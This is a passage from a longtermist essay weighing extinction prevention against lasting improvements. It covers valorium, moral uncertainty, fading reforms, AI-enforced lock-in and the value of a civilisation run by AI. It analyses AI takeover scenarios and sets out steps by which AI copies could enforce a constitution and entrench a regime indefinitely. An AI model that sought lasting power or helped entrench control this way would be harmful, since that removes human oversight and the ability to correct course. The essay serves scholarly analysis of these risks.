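Dichotomy could also be true because the best uses of resources are far better than all the rest. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Extremity of the Best, and use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. For a hedonist, valorium might be the computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. A civilisation that made valorium would then have a future so good that a future spent making anything else would have almost no value by comparison.

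Extremity of the Best concerns all the ways in which future people are likely to use resources. It holds if the uses that do some good but fall clearly short of the best are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the very best uses. It isn't enough that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because people choose what to make. Nor is it enough that efficiency has a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme values are fairly common. In a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is about 13 times the mean if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, and about 65 times if the standard deviation is 2. For the best use to reach a thousand times the mean, it would have to lie much further out than the 99.9th percentile.

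Some people do report extremely good experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic attacks might be worth ten years of life. They may have been exaggerating, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, surveyed people online, asking them to compare the most intense pleasure they could remember with the second most intense, and to do the same for pain. They kept 97 responses after removing likely bots and careless answers. The median answer was that the most intense experience was twice as intense as the next, for both pleasure and pain. In computer simulations, a lognormal distribution of experiences matched the answers about pleasure better than a bell curve did.

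The same people also rated these experiences on a scale from 0 to 10. The median scores for pleasure were 9.6 for the most intense experience and 8.5 for the second, a ratio of only about 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think such scales squeeze the most intense experiences together near the top. But people may also have used "twice as intense" loosely to mean "much more intense". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy hypothesize that the most intense experiences are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. Even if they are right, the survey covers only experiences that human brains have already had, so it provides little evidence about whether valorium would be a thousand times better than what future people are otherwise likely to make.

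Research on perception points the other way. Our perceptions of light, sound and weight roughly follow Weber–Fechner laws, under which each tenfold increase in a stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. A thousandfold increase adds only three times as much as a tenfold one. There is some evidence that pleasant feelings work similarly. But a law like this could hold within each kind of experience even if some kinds are far better than others. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that new parents may get less than twice as much joy from holding twins as from holding one baby, though either might be thousands or even millions of times better than eating ice cream.

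They also ask readers to choose between ten years in which every moment is as good as a reader's best experiences so far, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral experience. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten good years seems to think the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. Most people would probably prefer the ten good years, or at least be unsure.

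These intuitions are weak evidence, because nobody can imagine an experience far beyond any they have had. They also compare valorium with the best moments of a human life, whereas Extremity of the Best is about how it compares with the average of the likely uses that fall short, which is a much lower standard. If a person's best moments are already 100 times as good as that average, valorium needs to be only ten times as good as those moments. Evolution may also have kept human joy well below what is possible. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring by dying within minutes, but nothing that happens in a few minutes can raise those chances by as much. So there was more reason for terrible pain to evolve than for equally intense joy. Minds with a different design might not have this limitation.

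All this evidence depends on the assumption that only pleasure and pain matter. If getting what one wants matters, we would need to know whether a being that wants something extremely intensely gains more from getting it than we would. If beauty matters in itself, we would need to know whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful object is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi see no way to tell and recommend agnosticism about the whole claim. In the earlier essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought a heavy-tailed distribution was likely, but that is a weaker claim than a thousandfold gap.

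The philosopher Tyler John goes much further in *Power Laws of Value*, an essay for the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025). He suggests that moral value follows a power law across the things humans like and want to promote, with a few of them accounting for nearly all of it. He points out that 86 billion neurons could make one human brain, 430 rat brains or a vast number of nematode worms, and argues that one of these options is probably much better than the others. It would be a strange coincidence, he thinks, if the human brain were the best possible use of them. John also cites Bostrom's calculation that the best possible computers could use matter about 10^20 times as efficiently as brains. If people mostly go on making things that resemble human lives, John thinks the future might capture as little as 10^−20 of the value it could have had.

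One commenter objected that how rare something is among possible things is a poor guide to whether people will build it, and that value need not follow a power law. John largely accepted these points. He also took seriously a reply that moral anti-realists could make, which is that our values evolved on Earth and may not determine whether a computer full of bliss is better than a slightly different computer. Someone who remained indifferent after learning all the facts would be satisfied by a much wider range of futures. John doubted that he would remain indifferent, because arguments had changed his mind about the value of insect lives.

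A future with only a tiny share of the best feasible future's value need not be bleak. On John's view, the present world might have only a minute fraction of the possible value even if it had no wars, diseases or factory farms. People in a future worth 10^−5 of the best could be happier than anyone alive today.

### When groups divide the stars

Even if Extremity of the Best is true, futures may not be all or nothing. Different groups may control different parts of space, especially if star systems are easy to defend, and only some of those groups may make valorium. As MacAskill and Assadi point out, the value of the future would then rise smoothly with the share of resources held by the groups that make it.

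Suppose valorium-makers control 10% of the star systems, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value from each one. The future is worth 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.1009 times as much as the best one. If the valorium-makers get 11% instead, it is worth 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 = 0.1109 times as much. One more percentage point of the stars adds almost 0.01.

That is a large gain for such a modest change. If the chance of survival is 80%, the change raises expected value by about 0.008. Work to prevent extinction would have to raise the chance of survival from 80% to about 88% to do as much good, since survival is worth only 0.1009 without the change. Yet nobody would call a future an existential catastrophe because it had 10% rather than 11%. The example leaves out trade between the groups, which could help the valorium-makers get more of what they want. The same reasoning applies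 to individuals, who may spend part of their wealth on the best things and the rest on themselves.

If value has a low upper limit, how star systems are split among groups matters less. A group that had 10% of all star systems and put a common-sense utopia in each would already be almost at the limit, and having 11% would hardly add anything. But if other groups create suffering, and badness has no limit, the value of the future could still vary enormously with the size of their share.

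The commenter who argued that people with de dicto motives would converge also replied to the argument from division. If space were divided among a vast number of groups instead of a few, the differences between them would average out, so almost all surviving futures would have about the same value. That would support Dichotomy, and the most important thing would be to avoid extinction before the division.

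Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of making valorium. With ten equal groups, the share of space devoted to valorium has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, so futures differ a great deal. With a million equal groups, it is only 0.03 percentage points, so nearly every surviving future devotes very close to 10% of space to valorium.

But a uniform result isn't necessarily hard to change. If better education before space settlement raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the total share would almost certainly rise to about 11%. Having a million groups makes that gain more reliable without making it smaller. The groups are also unlikely to be independent, since they would share a history and perhaps the same laws and AI advisers. If these influences gave every group a 5% chance in some futures and a 15% chance in others, the total would be close to 5% or 15%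 however many groups there were. The reply succeeds only if nothing we do now can affect large numbers of groups together, and people who write the rules for settling space would be in a good position to affect them.

### Uncertainty about what is valuable

Nobody can be certain which theory of value is correct, and averaging over several theories tends to fill the gap between the clusters. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 on both of two theories, and someone gives 50% probability to the linear view and 50% to a bounded view with a limit so low that common-sense utopia is worth 0.99. The utopia is worth almost nothing on the linear view, so its average value is about 0.495, midway between the clusters.

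However, this assumes that the best feasible future is equally important on both theories. Suppose instead that they agree about the importance of one common-sense utopia, which we set to 1. The best feasible future is then worth 10^22 on the linear view but only about 1.01 on the bounded view, for an average of 5 × 10^21. The utopia is worth 2 × 10^−22 of the best, which puts it back in the bottom cluster. The probabilities haven't changed, but the result depends almost entirely on the linear view because the stakes are far higher on that view.

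Philosophers have proposed several ways to put theories on a common scale, but MacAskill and Assadi note that there is no consensus on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. We could assume that all theories agree on the gap in value between the best and worst possible outcomes, or between zero and either extreme. We could give each theory the same variance across possible outcomes. Or we could choose two outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe, and assume that all theories agree on how much they differ in value.

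Giving the best feasible future the same value on every theory makes the linear view's weight in ordinary decisions depend, oddly, on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, someone using this method would have had to cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been. They find it more plausible to equalise variance, or to reason directly about which outcomes two theories would value alike. On either approach, the best feasible future matters more on the unbounded view.

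The method used to compare value across theories can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one, for someone who divides their confidence equally between three theories. The first puts no limits on value, the second limits it in both directions, and the third has only an upper limit, so that the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible dystopia. If all three theories are scaled to give the best feasible future the same value, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction because of the dystopia. Equalising variance makes the cautious plan slightly better, while direct comparison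 makes the ambitious plan much better.

A supporter of Dichotomy could therefore argue that uncertainty doesn't matter much, as long as the stakes are highest under the theories that make futures dichotomous. Each of the three defences of Dichotomy needs its own version of this argument.

Someone might think that societies will converge on near-best futures if moral realism is true, and that much less is at stake if it is false. MacAskill and Assadi answer that realism wouldn't guarantee convergence, since people could avoid or ignore the moral truth. The commenter who raised the point about many groups also doubted that much less would be at stake if realism were false. Many anti-realists care about helping the poor as much as realists do, and don't think helping them would matter any less if there were no moral facts.

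The argument also fails for bounded value. MacAskill and Assadi find that, under each of these methods, the best outcomes are at most as good on a view with a low upper limit as on a view without one. Bounded theories therefore can't outweigh their rivals by assigning more value to the best outcomes.

The argument works best for Extremity of the Best. If we compare theories by giving them the same variance, or by assuming they agree on how bad a stubbed toe is, the best outcomes are much better if the claim is true than if it is false. Even someone who thought the claim improbable might then have to act mainly as if valorium were a thousand times better than anything else.

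The same reasoning applies to theories with even higher stakes. Suppose a person gives a 10% probability to the best uses being a thousand times better than the rest, 1% to their being 100,000 times better, and 0.1% to their being ten million times better. Multiplying each probability by its stakes gives 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each theory is less likely than the one before but counts for more, and if the series goes on for ever, the expected value of the best uses is infinite, like the expected payout in the St Petersburg game. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that these methods give too much weight to extreme theories. Even if someone accepted the result, the division of resources would still matter, because half a universe of valorium has half the value of a whole one, however good valorium is.

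## Whether the effects would last

Even if surviving futures differ enormously in value, maxipok could be right because extinction is permanent, while improvements to values or institutions may fade. In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen suggested that this could make it much harder to improve the far future than to save it. The key exception, he said, would be some kind of lock-in event.

### The arithmetic of fading

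Suppose a reform makes every year better by an amount d, and each year there is a small, constant chance r that something undoes it. The chance that the reform is still in force after t years is e^(−rt). Its expected value over T years is therefore

d × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

If r is 1/1000 and T is a billion years, this comes to about 1,000d. A reform that lasted the whole period would be worth a billion d, a million times as much.

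If each year of civilisation is worth 1, a reform that makes life 1% better but fades at this rate is worth 10. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10 million if civilisation would otherwise last a billion years. Improving values or institutions could therefore be a thousand times easier than preventing extinction and still do far less good.

But the result changes if the reform has even a small chance of becoming permanent. A 1% chance adds about ten million d, 10,000 times what the reform was worth before. Even a one-in-a-million chance doubles its value. For the reform that makes life 1% better, a 1% chance of permanence is worth 100,000, a hundredth as much as the percentage point of extinction risk. A 50% chance would make the reform worth half as much as that percentage point. So the case against trajectory change depends more on how likely a few reforms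 are to become permanent than on how quickly most reforms fade.

### Events that cancel an effect

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* includes this kind of fading in a comparison between helping people now and helping the far future. He points out that an action makes a lasting difference only if the better state lasts and the worse state would have lasted without the action. If a country bans a cruel practice today but would otherwise have banned it in fifty years, the ban makes a difference for only fifty years, even if nobody ever repeals it.

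In Tarsney's model, an "exogenous nullifying event" is one after which it no longer matters whether the original effort succeeded. If the effort saved civilisation, a later catastrophe might destroy it anyway. If humans had died out instead, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a new civilisation. The model's r is the combined rate of both kinds of event. If civilisation stays on Earth at its present size, the model has the same form as the formula above.

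Tarsney applies his model to a donor who can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, buying about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk. He assumes, very cautiously, that all of humanity's labour for the next thousand years could cut that risk by only one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that cut, about two parts in 10^14. If civilisation never leaves the solar system, reducing existential risk is better only if events that would nullify the effect happen less than about once in 83 million years. If civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold is once in 7,400 years.

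The thresholds depend heavily on how cautious his assumptions are. If spending $1 million reduced the risk by one part in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, reducing existential risk would be the better option even without space settlement, as long as nullifying events happened less often than about once in 170 years. Space settlement also makes r more important. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so over part of the range, making nullifying events ten times rarer makes reducing existential risk about 10,000 times as valuable.

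Nobody knows what r is, and Tarsney argues against relying on a single best guess. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that r is 1/1000 and a 1% chance that it is practically zero should average the value of the effects in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. Nearly all of that average comes from the second case. Tarsney finds that allowing for this uncertainty makes the case for longtermism much more robust. But the case may then rest on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and many people think it fanatical to base decisions on them. It therefore matters whether the chance that the effects are permanent is one in a million or one in ten.

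### How AI could make things permanent

Very little in human history has stayed fixed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this is weak evidence about the future, because the main causes of change could disappear. Rulers die, they can't precisely choose the next generation's values, and the institutions they leave behind drift away from their aims. New inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals upset the plans of whoever is in power. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes, possibly within years or decades if it greatly speeds up technological progress.

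MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. The feature can still change after it is locked in. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its government might later change beyond recognition, yet the far future might still depend on which country had become dominant. Lock-in is a matter of degree, because the definition sets no exact level for "notable".

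Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could enforce a set of rules indefinitely. As MacAskill retells it, a government that dominated the world would take four steps:

1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing that constitution.
2. It gives the AI the power to do so. The AI might run the country, or the government might build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and follow the AI's rulings in disputes.
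3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Even without a world government, a single country could do the same at home and keep its share of power. Two countries could also enforce a treaty this way if each could inspect the other's AIs closely enough to trust them.

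Other technologies could lock in values more directly. A dictator who designs most new minds could give them values that support the regime, and would then hardly need to watch them. Parents and companies could also lock in values without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, designing new minds to share today's moral views could end it. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to be so certain of a doctrine that no evidence could ever change their mind.

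Space settlement could preserve the distribution of power even if nobody dominates. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Attackers would have to cross light years and hit precise targets, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Whoever settled a system first could keep it for as long as they liked. If systems belonged to whoever reached them first, the groups that were most powerful at the start would keep most of the resources, while an auction would favour the richest. Owners might later trade or give away systems, but the first allocation would still strongly affect the final one.

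The opportunity to reach other star systems may come soon after advanced AI. MacAskill estimates that the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. But defenders may not keep their advantage, since castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them. The argument that the effects would last requires defence to be easier than attack once technology has stopped advancing, and nobody can test that now.

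### Power that renews itself

A group can also lock in its rule without starting out with the technology to make it permanent. MacAskill imagines world government leaders who can be confident of keeping power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage of their rule, the first stage lasts ten years, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. It takes 27 stages to pass a billion years, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^27, or about 6%. If the risk instead stayed at 10% per decade, they would almost certainly lose power within a thousand years. They last longer in the first case because the risk per year halves with each stage, so MacAskill's argument depends on each period of power making the next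 one more secure. The longest-lived regimes in history have not managed this for more than a few stages, but none of them had AI.

The same reasoning applies to people who want to spread power rather than seize it. A reform only has to last until a lock-in and affect what becomes permanent, rather than last a million years by itself. Suppose that events undo a typical reform at a constant rate of once every 50 years. The reform has a 55% chance of still being in force in 30 years, but only about a one-in-20,000 chance in 500. If there is a 20% chance of a lock-in 30 years from now, and a reform still in force then would have a 10% chance of becoming part of it, the reform's chance of becoming permanent is 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.1, or about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show that ordinary political reforms can matter for the very long run if a lock-in is near, and mostly can't if it is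 centuries away.

Beckstead credited the US Constitution with changing the world's trajectory for centuries, and MacAskill thinks its effects could last far longer. If the United States built superintelligent AI first and founded AI-enforced institutions on the Constitution's liberal values, the country's founders would have influenced the far future, even though they had no technology that could make their influence last that long.

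### How likely lock-in is this century

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, so he expects events by 2100 to settle about a third of our present uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that the future will be either very good or worthless, with equal probability. If this century's events were equally likely to raise the chance of a very good future to 79% or lower it to 21%, they would remove about a third of the variance and leave most of the uncertainty in place.

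He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than extinction and AI takeover, partly because advanced AI seems close. When he wrote in August 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. He also expects rapid progress in AI to concentrate power, because even a small lead could quickly become a decisive one. Those in power would have strong reasons to secure their position, at first so they could control dangerous new weapons and later because they might live to enjoy their power for thousands of years.

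Judging by history, people would almost certainly try to lock in their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Even well-intentioned leaders may feel they have to act, since a liberal government that leaves the future open risks losing it to a fascist one. But most past attempts to fix a society's values for good have failed. Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass, for example, and there are still Catholics in England. The claim that future attempts would succeed therefore rests almost entirely on the new technology.

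In the symposium, MacAskill called lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, especially if extinction means that no intelligent life from Earth ever recovers. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he added that a lot might depend on what lock-in means and that he hadn't thought much about it. *Beyond Existential Risk* claims only that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction.

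They may disagree more about the comparison than about lock-in itself. Someone who accepted both MacAskill's 1% to 5% for extinction and Mogensen's ranking could still give lock-in a probability of 2%. If a reform had a one-in-ten chance of becoming part of that lock-in, its chance of permanence would be 0.2%. By the formula, it would then be worth two million d, compared with 1,000d if it always faded.

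However, permanence is not enough. MacAskill also requires that history could easily have gone without the effect, that the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that it predictably changes the expected value of the future. A lock-in could easily meet the first two conditions but fail the third. If we can't tell whether a particular rule for allocating star systems would make the far future better or worse, making it permanent has no expected benefit. Tarsney finds it more plausible that we don't know how to improve the far future than that we lack the power to. He thinks that someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could almost certainly improve it, for example by writing a book of instructions with so many new discoveries in it that world leaders would believe it.

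### Whether a lock-in could hold

According to several objections, an AI-enforced constitution would not keep its meaning for millions of years, even if someone could set one up. New evidence can change the concepts people use to state their aims. Suppose the constitution gives every person one vote, and then a digital mind makes a million copies of itself. Whether they count as one person or a million depends on facts and distinctions that the constitution's authors may never have considered. Reloading the original AI would not help much if it had never encountered the problem either. Someone would first have to teach it about the new world, and this might change its aims.

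Designers could reduce this danger by storing an AI's goals separately from its knowledge, so that it could learn without its goals changing, but today's AI systems don't separate the two cleanly. Designers could also teach many copies of the original in different ways and trust only the conclusions on which the copies agree. And lock-in doesn't require every detail of the constitution to survive. If the AI's successors interpreted "person" in different ways but always kept the founding dynasty in power, the dynasty would still be locked in.

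A second objection is that an agent that behaves even slightly at random will sooner or later do something out of character, which might take society out of a state that seemed permanent. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its chance of collapsing in any one year must be below about one in 1.4 billion, which is far lower than any human institution has achieved.

Running several copies of an AI can make it extremely rare for random errors to change their joint decisions. Suppose 21 copies decide by majority vote, each has a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, and the others repair it at the end of the year. The majority will go wrong only if at least 11 fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that happening even once in a billion years is about one in 30 million.

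But copies of the same AI share the same weaknesses. A clever argument or an unusual situation that misleads one copy may mislead them all, whether there are 21 or 21 million. If such a shared failure has a one-in-a-million chance each year, the regime will last about a million years on average. That is far less than a billion years, but still a thousand times as long as the fading reform. Copying therefore protects well against damaged hardware and stray errors, but much less well against anything that changes the minds of all the copies at once.

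### Survival has to last too

The case for preventing extinction also depends on whether its effects last, because saving civilisation this century gains a billion years only if nothing destroys it later. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*.

In his simplest model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, every century is worth v, and every century has the same risk r of extinction. If we survive this century, it and the ones that follow are worth v/r in expectation. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is

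(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilisation whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it is worth only one extra century. A higher risk gives us more to prevent, but it also means that we would probably not last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel out.

People who think both that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable therefore usually believe in a "time of perils". On this view, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in units of v, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

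| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the danger has very large value only if the danger is brief and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to stay alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

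Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the most worrying risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to underfund safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

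Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the danger. Bernard (2023) examines it in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and lists 18 premises that it may require. For example, aligned AI must be able to deal with all the other existential risks, stop anyone from building misaligned AI, and stay aligned indefinitely. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% probability, the probability that AI would end the danger would be 0.56%. Bernard offers this figure only as an illustration. The true probability could be far higher, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. An AI that could prevent pandemics, for instance, would probably also be good at stopping dangerous AI. He still thinks it reasonable to consider the probability low.

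An AI that stays aligned indefinitely and keeps the risk low for millions of years would be a kind of lock-in. It would need stable goals, lasting power and protection against rivals, just as an AI that enforced a constitution would. So someone who expects AI to make civilisation permanently safe can't easily dismiss the idea that AI could make a constitution permanent.

There are other ways to be safe, though, and some of them don't fix anyone's values. If people settled thousands of star systems, civilisation could survive the loss of most of them while its laws and beliefs went on changing. So survival could last much longer than a reform. If r is now the annual chance that something undoes the reform, and m is the annual chance that civilisation ends, the reform lasts 1/(r + m) years on average while civilisation lasts 1/m. With no limit on how long either can last, this gives:

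| Annual chance that the reform ends while civilisation survives | Annual chance that civilisation ends | Average life of the reform | Average life of civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 999 years | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 500,000 years | 1 million years |

Washing out gives survival a large advantage only in the second case, where civilisation becomes very safe but its values and institutions remain easy to change. In the first and third cases, survival lasts only twice as long as the reform. Defenders of maxipok who rely on washing out therefore have to explain why survival would become so secure while values and institutions did not. Widespread space settlement is probably their best answer, but it would help them less if star systems were easy to defend, because the groups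 that settled them could then preserve their values as well as survive.

### What a consistent sceptic should do

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term persistence scepticism for the view that the effects of everything short of the extinction of civilisation eventually fade, and points out that this view doesn't support maxipok. Permanent dictatorships count as existential catastrophes, but persistence sceptics think no dictatorship would be permanent. Their view instead supports maximising the probability that a civilisation originating with humans survives. If AI took over and killed everyone, it would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, so on this view most work on preventing AI takeover would lack a long-term justification. That work could still be well worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

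Human extinction may not leave our part of the universe empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the region. If both chances are 50%, nobody would replace us in a quarter of cases. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than if nobody could replace us, assuming the replacements would be as good as we are. Mogensen doubts that anything like human intelligence would evolve again, and if he is right, the reduction is smaller. A sceptic who declines to compare civilisations can't say that ours is better than whatever would replace it, so they can value human survival only for the chance that nothing would.

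Most longtermists think an AI takeover would make the far future worse. MacAskill argues that this already commits them to comparing one civilisation with another, since the alternative to human control is usually a future run by AI, not an empty one. He sees no strong reason to think we can make this comparison but can't judge whether the world would go better under lasting American or lasting Chinese dominance. In both cases, an event this century would affect how good civilisation is for as long as it exists.

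One objection is that human-run futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a future run by AI. This has some force, because it is easier to say that an AI indifferent to everyone's welfare would do badly than to rank two great powers. But the objection concerns how large the differences are and how well we can judge them, not whether they last. Anyone who makes it already accepts that an event this century could determine what kind of civilisation exists millions of years from now. They would need a further reason to think that the choice between a dictatorship and a plural order, each with AI to enforce its rules, could not have effects that last as long.

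## How much better one end state is than another

If this century's events can have lasting effects, their importance depends on how much better some end states are than others. Moving one percentage point of probability from one end state to another is worth 0.01 times their difference in value. Many longtermists treat extinction and AI takeover as worth about nothing, and survival as clearly good. All three judgements are open to dispute, and how some of the disputes are resolved could change the value of preventing a catastrophe several-fold or even make it negative.

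### Who might use the stars instead

Extinction reduces the value of the far future less if another civilisation replaces us. Let the future be worth 1 if human civilisation survives. Let r be the chance that another civilisation replaces us if we die out, and let q be the value of its future compared with ours. Preventing extinction is then worth 1 − r × q.

If we take MacAskill's chances for another species and for aliens, from Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, as 50% each, r is 0.75. Preventing extinction is then worth 75% less if our replacements would be as good as we are, and 37.5% less if they would be half as good. If they would be a third better, preventing extinction adds no value to the far future. So anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future has to believe that our replacements would not be much better than us.

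The figures also depend on what the disaster kills. MacAskill's estimate for another species assumes that most other mammals survive, as they might in a pandemic engineered to infect humans. If a disaster killed all complex life, only aliens could replace us, so r would be 0.5 and preventing the disaster would be worth 0.5, twice as much as preventing the pandemic.

Mogensen's doubts would remove most of that difference. In Tremlett's symposium, he cited Powell's *Contingency and Convergence* for the view that evolution is unlikely to produce a cumulative technological culture a second time. If the chance of a second one is only 5%, nobody replaces us in 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%, of the cases where a pandemic kills all humans. Humans are the only species known to have built such a culture, so there is little evidence either way. But the disagreement changes the value of preventing a pandemic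 by less than a factor of two.

Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, estimated how much of what our descendants could have settled would go to other space-faring civilisations if ours never existed. Under the more cautious of two existing estimates of how common such civilisations are (Finnveden, 2019), they would recover 64%. Under the estimate Riché prefers (Cook, 2022), they would recover at least 84%.

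Both figures depend on how Riché averages over possible universes. Nobody knows whether civilisations are crowded together or so rare that we have everything within reach to ourselves. He gives each possibility more weight the more our choices could achieve in it, and that depends on one's theory of rational choice:

- Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Our descendants would get the most resources in a universe with no competitors, so that possibility weighs heavily. Riché finds that the claim that others would take most of our share is then mostly incorrect.
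- Evidential decision theory also counts what our choice tells us about the choices of others. In a vast universe there may be exact copies of us, who will choose as we do. Such copies are more numerous where civilisations are more common, up to the point where most observers would already see aliens in the sky. This weighting produces the 64% and the 84%.

Riché suggests that someone unsure between the two theories may still follow the evidential one, because it multiplies the stakes by the number of copies. The choice then depends on which theory has the highest stakes, which many people will find as suspicious here as they do elsewhere. His figure would be higher if it included the chance that another species evolves on Earth, and lower if it included any decay of resources before the others arrive.

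Even if other civilisations would take our share, they might use it better or worse than we would. Riché thinks we know too little to expect human civilisation to do better or worse than an average one. If so, work against nuclear war or bioweapons is worth 84% less than it would be in an empty universe. MacAskill replied that this view is hard to square with thinking that people can raise or lower the value of our civilisation. If our efforts could move its value up or down from V, it seems arbitrary to assume that alien civilisations have a value of exactly V. He thought it more sensible to ask whether our prospects are better or worse than a random civilisation's. He also pointed out that replacement by aliens would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most.

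Aliens would reduce the value of our survival more than the value of making our civilisation better. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell assume that when two civilisations meet, they split evenly the resources that each would have used if the other had not existed. Suppose that without us, aliens would have used half of the resources within our reach, and used them as well as we do. If we survive, we hold 75% and they hold 25%. Our survival brings into use only the half that would have stayed empty, so it is worth 50% less than it would be without aliens. Making our civilisation better improves what happens with the 75% we hold, so it is worth 25% less. If aliens would instead have used 84% of the resources, which is Riché's figure, survival loses 84% of its value and improvement loses 42%.

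### What an AI civilisation would be worth

If AI takes over, there will almost certainly be a successor, since the AI itself can settle the stars. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of an existential catastrophe in which a misaligned AI creates a future of near-zero value. The argument that such a future would have near-zero value usually combines an assumption about sentience with one about goals.

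Bostrom has called a future full of activity but without experience "a Disneyland without children". Colbourn expects a single AI that has no experiences and values nothing humans value, partly because it would share no biology or evolutionary history with us. Manheim argued in the symposium that AI systems without consciousness would probably be simpler to build and more useful, so there would be little reason to make conscious ones.

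MacAskill thinks there is at least an 80% chance that many conscious AIs would exist after a takeover. Colbourn thought AI was unlikely to become conscious. Moorhouse replied that the octopus seems to be conscious, though its last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved at least twice, or the worm was conscious too, in which case about a thousand nerve cells may be enough. Colbourn accepted that consciousness could have arisen more than once, but he didn't change his view about AI. The octopus example shows that consciousness doesn't need a brain built like ours, but not that it can exist without living cells, since octopuses and humans both have them.

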